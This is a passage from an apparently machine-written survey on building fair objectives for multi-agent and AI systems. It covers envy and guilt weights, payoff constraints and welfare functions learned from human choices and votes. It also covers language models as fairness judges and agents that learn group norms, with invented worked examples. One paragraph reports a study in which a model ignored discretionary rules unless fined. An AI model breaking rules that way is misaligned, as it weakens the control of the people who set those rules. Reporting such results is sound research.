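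Fair agents can also be easy to exploit. The guilty agents in Cleanup succeeded only when most or all of the group shared their guilt, and Hughes and colleagues call them "quite exploitable". The Prisoner's Dilemma with logarithms shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose each player gets 2 from mutual defection, and the other payoffs are again 6, 4 and 1. With an altruism level between 0.29 and 0.63, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria, so training may still end in defection. Above 0.63, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, but only because an altruistic agent now prefers to cooperate with a defector, getting 1 while its partner gets 6. A selfish partner can therefore exploit any agent altruistic enough to remove the bad equilibrium. Tests among identical agents will not reveal this, so a designer should replace one agent with a selfish learner and compare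 payoffs.

Weights that work in one game may fail in another. Guilt solved Cleanup and did little in Harvest, while envy did the reverse. The size of a weight is also hard to transfer between games. The best guilt weight for Hughes and colleagues was 0.05, far below the 2/3 that agent 1 needs in the Bach and Stravinsky game, but their reward function penalized the same lead at every step. If the running totals faded by 5% per step, one apple's lead over everyone else would count 20 times, and a weight of 0.05 would cancel the apple's whole value. Changing only the rate of fading would then change the total guilt penalty. A designer can check how much a weight depends on the game by retraining with different payoffs and episode lengths. Estimating the weights from people's choices avoids tuning by hand, but the estimates may be just as specific to the games people played.

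Finally, envy and guilt depend on comparing rewards between agents, which may have no common unit. Suppose agent 2 has an envy weight of 0.2. In the original game, agent 2 values (4, 1) at 0.4 and (2, 2) at 2, so it would accept either. If a developer multiplies agent 1's rewards by 10 to speed up training, the rewards become (40, 1) and (20, 2), which agent 2 values at −6.8 and −1.6. Agent 2 now prefers failure to both, although only the scale of agent 1's rewards has changed.

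Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, notes that raw payoff gaps are not comparable between negotiations and divides each gap by the sum of the two payoffs. The resulting measure stays the same when both parties' units change by the same factor, but not when only one party's units change. For example, halving agent 1's rewards lowers the measure for (4, 1) from 0.6 to 0.33 and raises it for the equal outcome from 0 to 0.33. Among the alpha-fair functions, only the sum of logarithms ranks outcomes the same way when one agent's units change, and it needs positive payoffs. Zimmer and colleagues could not apply alpha-fairness directly to their traffic lights because the rewards were negative waiting times.

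### Constraints when the agent acts

Singh argues that training signals alone cannot reliably produce fair agreements, and that a system should also enforce constraints when it produces one. Part of the evidence comes from Deal or No Deal, a dataset of negotiations in which two people divide books, hats and balls. Agents that imitated the human negotiators reached nearly equal payoffs, with a gap of 0.009 on Singh's measure. When the agents were trained further to maximise their own reward, the gap rose to 0.257. Other researchers have restored nearly equal divisions by changing the training or the market rules, but these changes don't guarantee them.

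Singh's system recommends payoffs to two negotiating parties. It starts from random numbers and refines them over 200 steps, using patterns learned from earlier negotiations. At every step, a correction raises the payoff of any party below its fallback or below a reference share, and narrows the gap between the two payoffs. The correction doesn't change the trained model, so an operator can adjust the correction's strength without retraining.

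In three collections of negotiations, the correction raised the share of cases in which both parties got more than their fallback from 49%, 7% and 4% to at least 99.7% in each. With the correction, the parties' total payoff was 1% to 3% below that of the Nash solution.

These results show that the correction works, but they are weaker evidence that training must fail. The fallback was zero, so the test required only that each party get something. Singh estimates that the two older agents in Deal or No Deal passed it about 88% and 90% of the time without any correction, so a model that passes 4% of the time has probably learned badly. Singh included a fairness penalty in training, but changing its weight made no difference to the results at the best correction strength, which suggests that the penalty had little influence. It is still sound to conclude, more modestly, that an agent that meets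 a requirement nine times in ten is not good enough where the requirement must always hold.

The 99.7% also describes the recommended payoffs, before the system converts them into a division of actual items. The conversion can break a constraint, and when fallbacks are above zero, how often it does depends on the data. A designer should therefore check the final action.

The same idea can be used for agents that act for themselves. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, both agents could add one rule to whatever they have learned: play S whenever agent 2's average payoff so far is below 1.5, and otherwise play B. They would then alternate between B and S, as under the algorithm of Tossou and colleagues, with average payoffs of (3, 1.5). This floor is in agent 2's own units, so nobody has to compare the two agents' rewards, and rescaling agent 2's rewards and the floor together would not change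 how the agents play. A limit on the gap between the agents' payoffs would require such a comparison.

The rule still works only if both agents follow it. If agent 1 belongs to another company and keeps playing B, agent 2 can refuse to go along with this, but refusing cannot raise its own average. The floor can also be too high to meet, since no agreement in this game gives agent 2 more than 2. Someone also has to choose the floor of 1.5, which is the same choice between ways of dividing the payoffs that the designer faced when writing the reward.

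## Learn the objective from people's choices and votes

A designer picked the floor of 1.5, the envy weight and the parameter a, but can instead estimate such numbers from people's choices. The designer decides whom to ask and in what role, what to ask them, and which family of formulas to fit to their answers, then checks the fitted formula on new cases. The designer's judgement still matters, because each of these decisions can change the result.

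### Participants, judges and people behind a veil

Suppose we ask people whether the agents in the Bach and Stravinsky game should end at (4, 1) or (2, 2). We could ask bargainers or impartial judges, as the earlier experiments did. We could also ask people who will be paid as one of the agents but do not yet know which. The philosopher John Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance and argued that people behind it cannot tailor a principle to their own advantage.

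Rawls expected people behind the veil to protect whoever ends up worst off, which favours (2, 2). The economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average, which favours (4, 1), because someone with an equal chance of being either agent would get 2.5 on average instead of 2.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five studies with 2,508 British participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of unequal quality, and chose one of two principles for an AI assistant: help the worst-off members, or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had, and the others chose before finding out.

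In the largest study of the basic design, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.6, enough to raise support from 40% to 63%. The effect also appeared in three of the other four studies, including one in which people controlled a character in real time. Afterwards, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose by it, 66% of the people who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now lose by it, only about 30% of either group kept their choice.

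Someone who dislikes risk would choose (2, 2) behind a veil even if they didn't care about equality, so Weidinger and colleagues measured attitudes to risk and asked people to explain their choices. In the first study, risk attitudes accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness for 51.2%. That counts against the risk explanation, but people gave their reasons after choosing and may have been justifying choices they had made on other grounds.

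In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the harvests. The veil then had no significant effect. With 235 participants, the study may have missed a modest effect, but the wording probably matters, since one of the original descriptions referred to "the players who are most disadvantaged". A laboratory veil also hides very little. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a wealthy person behind one still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy.

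Impartial judges are the simplest choice for learning an objective that is meant to be fair, because their own risk does not influence their answers. The veil of ignorance is useful when the people affected want to decide for themselves. Answers from participants who know their positions are best used only to predict which rules they will accept.

### Divisions, comparisons and ratings

An exact division provides a lot of information, but people find it hard to produce one when there are many parties or indivisible items. Choosing between two outcomes is easier. Language model developers already collect such comparisons to train their systems, often from many people who each answer a few.

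Asking each person for only one comparison may not give the designer enough information. Suppose half the respondents choose (4, 1) and half choose (2, 2). Everyone might be indifferent between the two outcomes, or the two halves might disagree strongly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews proofs that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, and so cannot show which outcome an egalitarian objective should prefer. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population.

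People can also rate improvements directly. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 British adults about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. If raising someone from 2 to 3 is worth 100, the median answer for raising someone from 9 to 10 was 49. From the ratings for each step, they estimated the inequality parameter of the alpha-fair function at a = 0.48, which makes the function close to the sum of the square roots of everyone's satisfaction.

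The estimate depends heavily on the question. Layard and Oparina compare it with a 2026 study by Crispin Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. On a scale where raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a rise from 8 to 10 was worth between about 2 and 13, depending on how the answers were combined. This corresponds to values of a between about 1.8 and 3.3 in the alpha-fair family. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, a = 0.48 would select (4, 1), while a = 1.8 would select a coin that gives (2.54, 1.73) on average. The format of the question would affect the result more than any disagreement about fairness among respondents.

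Confusion also affects the estimate. One respondent in five told Layard and Oparina that the questions made no sense at all, and the estimate for that group was −0.10, which means no aversion to inequality. Among people who found the questions clear, it was between 0.6 and 0.7. A designer should ask people whether they understood the questions, and report the estimate with and without those who did not.

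### A family with one parameter

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, studied how much data a designer needs to recover a welfare function from past decisions. They used the power mean. With two parties who count equally, it is

M(u1, u2) = [ (u1^p + u2^p)/2 ]^(1/p).

This ranks outcomes exactly as the alpha-fair function does with a = 1 − p, so the two families are the same for this purpose. They are appealing because a short list of axioms leads to them, so the designer assumes the family and estimates only the parameter.

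If everyone counts equally, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of parties. If the designer must also estimate how much each party counts, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parties times that logarithm. For 18 parties, ignoring constants, that means 18 times as many comparisons. Careless answers also raise the bound on the data needed, by a factor of about 1.6 if a known 10% of answers are wrong at random and by a factor of 25 if 40% are.

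Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with the estimated preferences of 18 people involved in a food charity, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. They chose a welfare function, generated noisy decisions from it and then recovered the function from those decisions. The results show that the method works when the true function belongs to the assumed family, but they do not show that any real charity follows such a function. The estimates varied more when p was negative, because changing p then makes little difference to the predicted choices, so strongly egalitarian judges are hard to tell apart.

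If officials have favoured one neighbourhood for years, weights fitted to their decisions to estimate how much each party counts will show that favouritism. This is useful for an audit, but a system trained to imitate those officials will continue the favouritism. A designer committed to impartiality should fix equal weights and estimate only p.

### A worked fit with invented answers

Suppose 20 impartial judges each answer five questions. Each question offers a choice between (2, 2) and an unequal outcome (x, 1), where x is 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8. For a below 2, the unequal outcome is better once x exceeds a threshold that depends on a. The threshold is 3 for a = 0, about 3.34 for a = 0.5, 4 for a = 1 and about 5.83 for a = 1.5. If a is 2 or more, (2, 2) is better however large x is.

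Real judges make mistakes, especially when two outcomes are almost equally good. Pardeshi and colleagues model this by making the probability of choosing (x, 1) equal to 1/(1 + e^(−τd)), where d is log M(x, 1) − log M(2, 2) and a higher τ means more consistent answers. We try many values of a and τ and keep the pair that makes the observed answers most probable. The answers in the table are invented.

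| x | Judges choosing (x, 1), out of 20 (invented) | Number predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.6 |

The best fit is a = 1.5 with τ = 14.4. At x = 6, M(6, 1) is 2.017 and M(2, 2) is 2, so d is 0.0085 and the predicted share is 53%. Even with τ refitted for each alternative, these answers are about two million times less probable under a = 1 and about 300,000 times less probable under a = 2. If the answers are independent, the 95% range for a is about 1.4 to 1.6. In the Bach and Stravinsky game with a = 1.5, the coin selects B about a third of the time, and the average payoffs are (2.65, 1.67).

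### Checking the fit on new cases

A good fit to five questions doesn't show that the formula will work elsewhere. The easiest test is to double the payoffs. Any power mean ranks (10, 2) against (4, 4) exactly as it ranks (5, 1) against (2, 2), so about seven judges in 20 should again choose the unequal outcome. If many more or fewer do, no single value of a fits both sets of choices. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) develops welfare functions in which aversion to inequality rises or falls as everyone's payoffs grow. That could matter for a system that handles both small and very large amounts.

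The designer should also hold out some judges when fitting the formula, predict their answers, and compare those predictions with the predictions of a simple rule such as "always choose the equal outcome". The test cases should include outcomes the trained agents produce, because an agent that maximises a fitted formula may find outcomes unlike any the judges saw. Finally, the payoffs may be wrong. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) warns that utilities can be difficult to elicit, unstable or contested. Errors in them will distort the estimate of a.

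### Training a rule to win elections

A designer can look for a rule that people vote for instead of specifying a welfare function. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this with a four-player investment game in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of up to 10 coins each. Players decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule divided the fund among them.

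Suppose the richer player receives 10 coins and puts in 5, while the others receive 2 each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

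Under the third rule, the richer player ends the round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. Rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone to share.

Koster and colleagues looked for a better rule in four steps:

1. They trained neural networks to imitate the contributions of people in earlier games.
2. They modelled how people vote. The best predictor was a player's own payout divided by the number of coins that player had received. In the model, a player whose total on this measure is 1 higher under rule A than under rule B votes for A about 80% of the time.
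3. They trained another network to divide the fund so that the simulated players would vote for its rule over the third rule in the table, which had beaten the other standard rules in simulated elections.
4. They let new groups of people play ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival, then vote on which to play again for money. The chance of getting a rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

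The trained rule also paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

| Rival | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| People trained and paid to win votes | 62.4% |

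The trained rule's narrow win over the third rule is the most informative result, because the third rule was the strongest standard rule and people could have written it down without training a model. In the most unequal games, the trained rule got 47.4% against it, which is not reliably different from a tie.

Players also voted largely according to what they had received themselves, so the training rewarded the network for pleasing participants rather than for matching their opinions about fairness. The voting model divides a player's payout by their starting coins, which favours poorer players in the simulated elections. An extra coin adds 0.5 to the score of a player who started with 2 coins, but only 0.1 to the score of one who started with 10. The researchers based this weighting on how people voted rather than choosing it themselves, but a designer who copies the method should know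 that the voting model includes it.

Later work has changed parts of the method. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, describes HCMD-zero, a version that needs no rival rules from researchers. It starts with a random rule, collects votes between two runs of it, trains a rule to do better, and repeats. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) again trained a planner on simulated people, this time in a game about sustaining a shared resource. They learned how people behave from data but chose the planner's objective themselves, which was to maximise the players' total return. This avoids the problems of voting but brings back the question of why the total should be the standard.

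### Language models in place of human judges

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, and there is some evidence that language models can substitute for them. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, cite a study in which simulated participants reproduced 76% of the main effects from 45 marketing papers. Tests of fairness judgements have been less encouraging.

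Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four language models from 2024 ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given people in a 2007 study. In one problem, three people share three items and 5 units of money. If each person gets a suitable item, they value their shares at 45, 40 and 45. Giving all the money to the second person makes all three values 45, and 55.1% of human respondents proposed this. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

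The results changed when the models chose from a menu of divisions. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of its answers to each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it in more than 70% of its answers overall. The other two models almost never did. The models' explanations suggest that producing a division was harder because they handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them most, which seldom leads to equality. At least part of the gap for GPT-4o and Claude therefore arose because they failed to find the equal division, not because they preferred another. Models from 2026 should find the arithmetic easy, so these percentages are a poor guide to what they would propose.

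More recent models still often disagree with people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates sharing ten items, and asked whether its share was acceptable or whether it wanted to swap. They compared each answer with that of one of 150 people who had seen the same questions. Agreement ranged from 55% to 67%, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, agreed 61% of the time, less than the small model Phi-4 at 67%. No model could have reached 100%, because people also disagree with each other. But agreement was lowest on the unclear cases, where a designer would most want advice.

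The models tended to approve of envy-free divisions and reject many others that people found acceptable. People sometimes accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, but the models almost never did. Two models trained on the human answers mostly learned to give the most common answer instead of reproducing the range of views. Because the models were judging their own shares, these results don't show how they would behave as impartial judges.

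Other studies also found that models' judgements are distributed differently from people's. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared how people and four models punished unfair divisions of 30 units when they could pay to do so. People punished more as the division became more unequal. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then hardly changed as inequality increased further. An envy weight estimated from those models would describe people badly at almost every level of inequality.

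Deck and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which groups behind a veil of ignorance had to agree on a principle for distributing income. Human groups preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Groups of language-model agents preferred the same principle but agreed on it much more consistently. Their judgements also depended on which model the researchers used and which language they described the agents in. A designer who relied on such agents might find the most popular principle but would underestimate how many people reject it. Language models can help find confusing questions before a survey, but the estimates should come from people.

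### Unfair majorities, unstable answers and rules nobody holds

A majority can vote for an unfair rule. If four people share 100 units that none of them had to earn, three of them can vote to take a third each and leave the fourth with nothing. Majority voting may also fail to produce a stable winner. With three people, the division (60, 40, 0) loses to (0, 60, 40), which loses to (40, 0, 60), which loses to the first division again. Koster and colleagues found no such cycle among the standard rules in their simulated elections, but one could occur in other games.

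Koster and colleagues reply that in their game, as in most societies, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, and that a designer could add protection for minorities to the objective. Their results suggest such protection is needed. The rule trained on selfish players paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one, and it did badly with real people because the rich player stopped contributing. The rich player was protected by being able to withhold money the others needed, but a minority with nothing to withhold would need a guaranteed minimum that no vote can remove.

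Answers also change with the wording and format of the question, as the neutral labels and the gambles showed. Defenders of learned objectives can fairly respond that framing affects designers' intuitions just as much, and that surveys at least let us measure the effect. The designer should use several formats and see whether the chosen outcome changes. If it does, the designer can use the data to rule out some outcomes but not to settle on one.

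Sampling presents a similar problem. Layard and Oparina used a representative sample and found no significant differences between the nations of the United Kingdom, but younger people, men and people with higher incomes were more averse to inequality. Most of the other experiments recruited whoever was available online. A larger sample does not help if it leaves out the people the system will affect. Those people may also have an incentive to mislead. Tacchetti and colleagues note that participants who know that a rule will be trained on their behaviour may act differently to influence it. Asking people to judge cases in which they have no stake reduces that risk.

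Averaging can produce a rule that nobody follows. Suppose ten of the 20 invented judges always choose the equal outcome and the other ten always choose the larger total. For every x above 3, half choose (x, 1), and the fitted model treats all 20 as nearly indifferent, although each is certain. Layard and Oparina use medians partly because they think the median voter's view should be decisive. Medians limit the influence of extreme answers, but the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

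Fitting each judge separately, as de Clippel and Rozen did, will reveal such a split. The designer can then put a few complete rules to a vote, including a compromise. Voters may accept the compromise even if none of them held that view beforehand. Koster and colleagues' network found a rule that nobody had proposed, and most people who tried it preferred it to equal shares. They voted after playing ten rounds under each rule, so their votes are better evidence of acceptance than a parameter averaged over people who never saw the rule it produces.

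## Make a group's norms the objective

Welfare functions, envy weights and rules trained on votes all give a designer one way to divide gains, which is then applied wherever the system runs. Some researchers would stop looking for the best division and instead have each agent act in ways the group around it would find acceptable.

In the Bach and Stravinsky game, whatever the people around them do, a utilitarian agent wants both players to choose B and an egalitarian agent wants both to choose S. A norm-following agent avoids whichever choice those people penalise. If it joins a population as agent 2 and everyone there plays B, following the norm gets it 1 and each partner 4, and it doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs to do this. Insisting on S for the sake of equality would leave it and its partners with nothing. But a norm-following agent will accept 1 indefinitely, because its objective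 gives it no reason to prefer a population in which agent 2 gets 2.

### Conventions, sanctions and norms

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of this idea. It starts with conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have done so before. For example, English speakers answer the phone with "hello", though another word would do as well. One test is to imagine rewriting an agent's memories so that everyone it had heard answer the phone said "duck duck duck" instead. If the agent would then say that too, it was following a convention. A carpenter's technique is not a convention, because people copy it for its results.

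A sanction is anything people say or do to show approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a frown. It need not reach its target, since others learn from it through gossip. A norm is behaviour that sanctions encourage, provided that the pattern of sanctioning is a convention and applies among strangers. Families and friends have their own standards, which depend on their shared history. A convention need not be a norm. For example, everyone may use bolts of the same gauge without disapproving of other gauges.

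What people approve of also changes with the setting. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone who belongs both to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club that favours smoky brands. The group doesn't care which brand a drinker chooses, and the club doesn't care about abstinence, so Leibo and colleagues see no way to put the two patterns of approval on one scale. People follow one pattern in one place and the other elsewhere. A welfare function could take the setting as an input, but someone would then have to write down the right formula for each setting, and a single formula was attractive because it avoided that work.

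Leibo and colleagues also reject the idea that people share values underneath their disagreements. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Michael Walzer, that people learn morality as part of a particular culture. People can't tell which parts of their morality other cultures share, because breaking a local rule feels as wrong as breaking a universal one. Any principles that everyone accepted would be too thin to guide much behaviour. Societies still function because courts, legislatures and customs settle conflicts between people who still disagree. On this view, a designer should worry less about finding the right values and more about keeping the people who lose from a decision willing to take part.

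Lasting disagreement about how to divide gains is good evidence against waiting for a consensus, but minimal principles can still be useful. A principle such as "don't waste anything" can rule out bad outcomes, even if it isn't enough to choose between the good ones. Nearly all the farmers in Paris and Tokyo who reached an agreement divided every hen, however much they differed over the shares.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome …*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), from the same research group, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the premise that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics under ideal conditions. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They recommend four design principles that don't rely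 on the axiom. AI systems should receive information about their setting, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, those systems should keep adapting to feedback, and several overlapping authorities should govern them.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and model people without rewards or preferences. People in this model act by completing patterns, much as a language model writes. Each person in effect answers "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The model treats even rationality as a norm, a community's standard for what counts as a good reason. The researchers don't deny that incentives work, but they argue that pattern completion explains the same facts more simply than reward does, because nobody has to choose the reward numbers first.

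Simplicity may be a reason to prefer one of two theories that explain the same facts, but it is little help to a designer deciding which agent to build. Anyone who trains agents with reinforcement learning still has to turn "act in ways this group would accept" into a reward.

### Agents that learn from punishment

In early work, researchers gave agents the norms and asked whether the agents could learn to uphold them. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield distinguished important rules, which affect people's welfare, from "silly rules", such as what colour to wear to a funeral. They showed that silly rules can help a group if they place little burden on members, because members get more chances to see whether the group still enforces its rules.

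In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea with learning agents. Eight agents at a time collected berries of 24 colours, each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. Each agent saw only the area around itself and could give up 20 points to fire a beam that took 35 points from its target.

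The researchers compared three versions of the game. The first had no rules. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour to the other agents, and whoever then hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The third added a taboo on one harmless berry, with the same colour change and the same reward.

Punishing a marked agent earned 15 and punishing an unmarked one lost 20, so firing had a positive expected reward only if the target was marked more than 57% of the time. Agents therefore had to learn to target marked agents reliably before punishment could deter anyone. Without rules, they never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too long after the berry. They improved with the poison taboo, and ate even less poison when a pointless taboo was added. The pointless taboo gave them more practice at punishing, and once they had learned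 to punish only marked agents, they did not go back to punishing others. The 2022 journal version called this "spurious normativity".

The benefit to the group's total reward was temporary, appearing mainly in the third and fourth tenths of training. Each correct punishment still lowered the group's total reward by a net 20 points, and each mistaken one lowered it by 55. The taboos and the rewards for enforcing them were built into the game, so the experiment shows how agents can learn to uphold a norm but not where the norm comes from.

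Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the given rules. In one of their games, which resembles Bach and Stravinsky, sixteen agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster when it covers more of the field. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but the agents disagree about which colour, and each would rather eat than plant.

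The agents learned as follows:

1. Each agent saw its own surroundings. It also received a public record of every occasion on which any agent could have punished another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired.
2. From this record, it trained a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at.
3. Its reward was its own berries, minus any penalties from punishment, plus a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier marked as disapproved. For punishing anything else, it lost twice that bonus.

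Groups of these agents settled on one colour more often than groups of ordinary learners, and they earned more total reward. They punished each other about as often as the ordinary learners, so the gain came from what they punished. Total reward also rose in a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The improvement was smaller when each agent learned only from punishments it had observed itself.

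The method strengthens whatever pattern appears early, and several groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. A field of red would have been worth twice as much to half the agents and the same to the rest, so the blue norm was not Pareto-optimal. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their agents might adopt only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

### Language models as newcomers

Leibo and colleagues (2024) conjectured that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms if they recognise which actions are sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in roughly that position. The model has its own errands to run in a simulated café, shop or similar place with a hidden norm. The researchers invented 50 such norms so that no model could know them beforehand. A norm may forbid a zone, require a particular exit or make people queue in a zigzag. The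 model can see what everyone does, and a red X appears on anyone who breaks the norm. After 200 steps, the model has to complete new errands without breaking the norm.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of episodes, though it completed 95.7% of its goals. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44.0%, rising to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so finding the norm was the main difficulty. Human participants reached 88%, which shows that people can do the task, but that figure uses the best of about four attempts at each norm and so doesn't measure average performance. Stronger models released since the study may do better.

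The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from watching others break the norm, and hardly at all from watching others comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this rule without penalty but dropped the rule only after it was penalized itself. In a real community, each violation a model learned from would also harm other people.

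Learning from others is difficult partly because communities have habits as well as norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small language model join two others in discussing exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol, and otherwise answered "No response." The newcomer could not find the norm just by remembering the last ten discussions. It did better when an extra module, sometimes running on a larger model, studied the discussions and edited its messages, but the results varied greatly with the type of norm.

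The researchers also gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied those as well. They then capped the newcomer's answers at 200 words and chose habits that used many words, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer kept copying them and ran out of words. With the strongest module, both its accuracy and its norm-following fell by more than half.

The newcomer could have told habits from norms, because members without a given habit still took part in the discussion. But an agent that copies everything is admitted, and it can find out which behaviours the group requires only by dropping one and risking a refusal. Copying an extra symbol is harmless, but when the behaviour is a way of dividing gains, such an agent could mistake one member's greed for the group's rule.

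An agent that knows a rule may still not follow it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B always complied with rules worded as commands, with or without a fine. When the wording left compliance to its discretion, it never complied without a fine and always did when the fine was medium or large. In every model tested, appeals to community norms produced more compliance than a reference to government regulation. A designer who relies on norms should therefore test both the norms and their wording.

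### What the affected people would agree to

Norms reflect what a group accepts now, including anything its weaker members accept only because they have to. Contractualism, a tradition in moral philosophy, instead bases standards on what the people affected would agree to through a fair process. Levine and colleagues explain in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) that this avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others. It also allows different standards for different kinds of AI system. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that each system be aligned with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people concerned.

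An agent can't assemble everyone before each decision, so Levine and colleagues suggest approximations that trade accuracy against time and computing power. A designer could have the agent apply a rule that the parties have already accepted, simulate a negotiation between them, or consult them.

Suppose an AI system manages bookings for a hall that a choir and a theatre group share, and the two groups have agreed to alternate Saturdays. The table gives the cost of each method and the chance that the parties would reject its result. All numbers in this example are invented.

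| Method | Cost | Rejected, routine request | Rejected, unusual request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule | €0 | 10% | 50% |
| Simulate a negotiation | €1 | 5% | 20% |
| Consult both groups | €20 | 2% | 2% |

The expected total cost is the cost of the method plus the chance of rejection times the harm a bad decision would do. For routine requests, the rule is cheapest when that harm is below €20, and simulation is cheapest from there to about €630. For unusual requests, the rule is cheapest below about €3, simulation from there to about €106, and consultation above that.

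Now the choir has a concert on a Sunday and asks for the theatre group's Saturday. The request is unusual and a bad decision would cause about €50 of harm, so the system simulates a negotiation. The extra Saturday is worth 10 to the choir, and the theatre group would lose 4 by giving it up. In return, the choir can offer some of its own later Saturdays, each worth 3 to either group. If they don't agree, they keep alternating and neither gains anything.

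| Saturdays the choir offers | Choir's gain | Theatre group's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |

The theatre group would refuse a single Saturday. Two Saturdays give the largest product of gains and the largest minimum gain, so the Nash and egalitarian solutions both select two. The utilitarian criterion gives a tie, because the gains always add up to 6. The system books the swap for two Saturdays, tells both groups, and consults them if either objects.

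This procedure still needs a bargaining solution. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, the Nash and egalitarian solutions differ, and a simulated negotiation would have to assume one of them or some other model of how people bargain. The fallback matters just as much. If the choir had every Saturday by custom, and the system took that as the fallback, the theatre group would have to offer something in exchange for each one. An ordinary Saturday is worth 3 to both groups, so no trade would benefit both, and the choir would keep every ordinary Saturday. The simulated agreement would preserve the custom, however it arose. To avoid this, the designer has to decide what each party is entitled to before the talks begin.

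The rejection rates also need checking. Deck and colleagues' simulated groups disagreed less than human groups did, so simulated parties may accept deals that real ones would refuse. The operator could consult the real parties in a random sample of the simulated cases and use their answers to correct the table.

### Unjust norms and powerful punishers

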